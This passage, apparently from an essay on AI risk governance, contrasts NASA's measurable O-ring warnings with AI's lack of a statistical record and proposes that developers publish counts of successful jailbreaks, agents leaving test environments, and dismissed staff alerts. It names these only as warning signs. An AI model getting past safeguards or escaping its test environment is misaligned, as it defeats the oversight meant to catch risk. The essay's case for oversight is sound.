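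The biggest difference is that AI has no comparable statistical record. Feynman could test the managers' estimate against 2,900 rocket flights, but if an AI developer puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 in 100,000, an outsider who suspects that the true figure is 1 in 100 has no easy way to prove it. NASA also had an early warning in O-ring damage, which it could measure after every flight, long before anyone died. The nearest equivalents for AI are probably successful jailbreaks, agents that leave their test environments and alerts that staff dismiss. If developers published counts of these for each release, along with the counts they had originally expected, outsiders could at least see whether the accepted level was rising.
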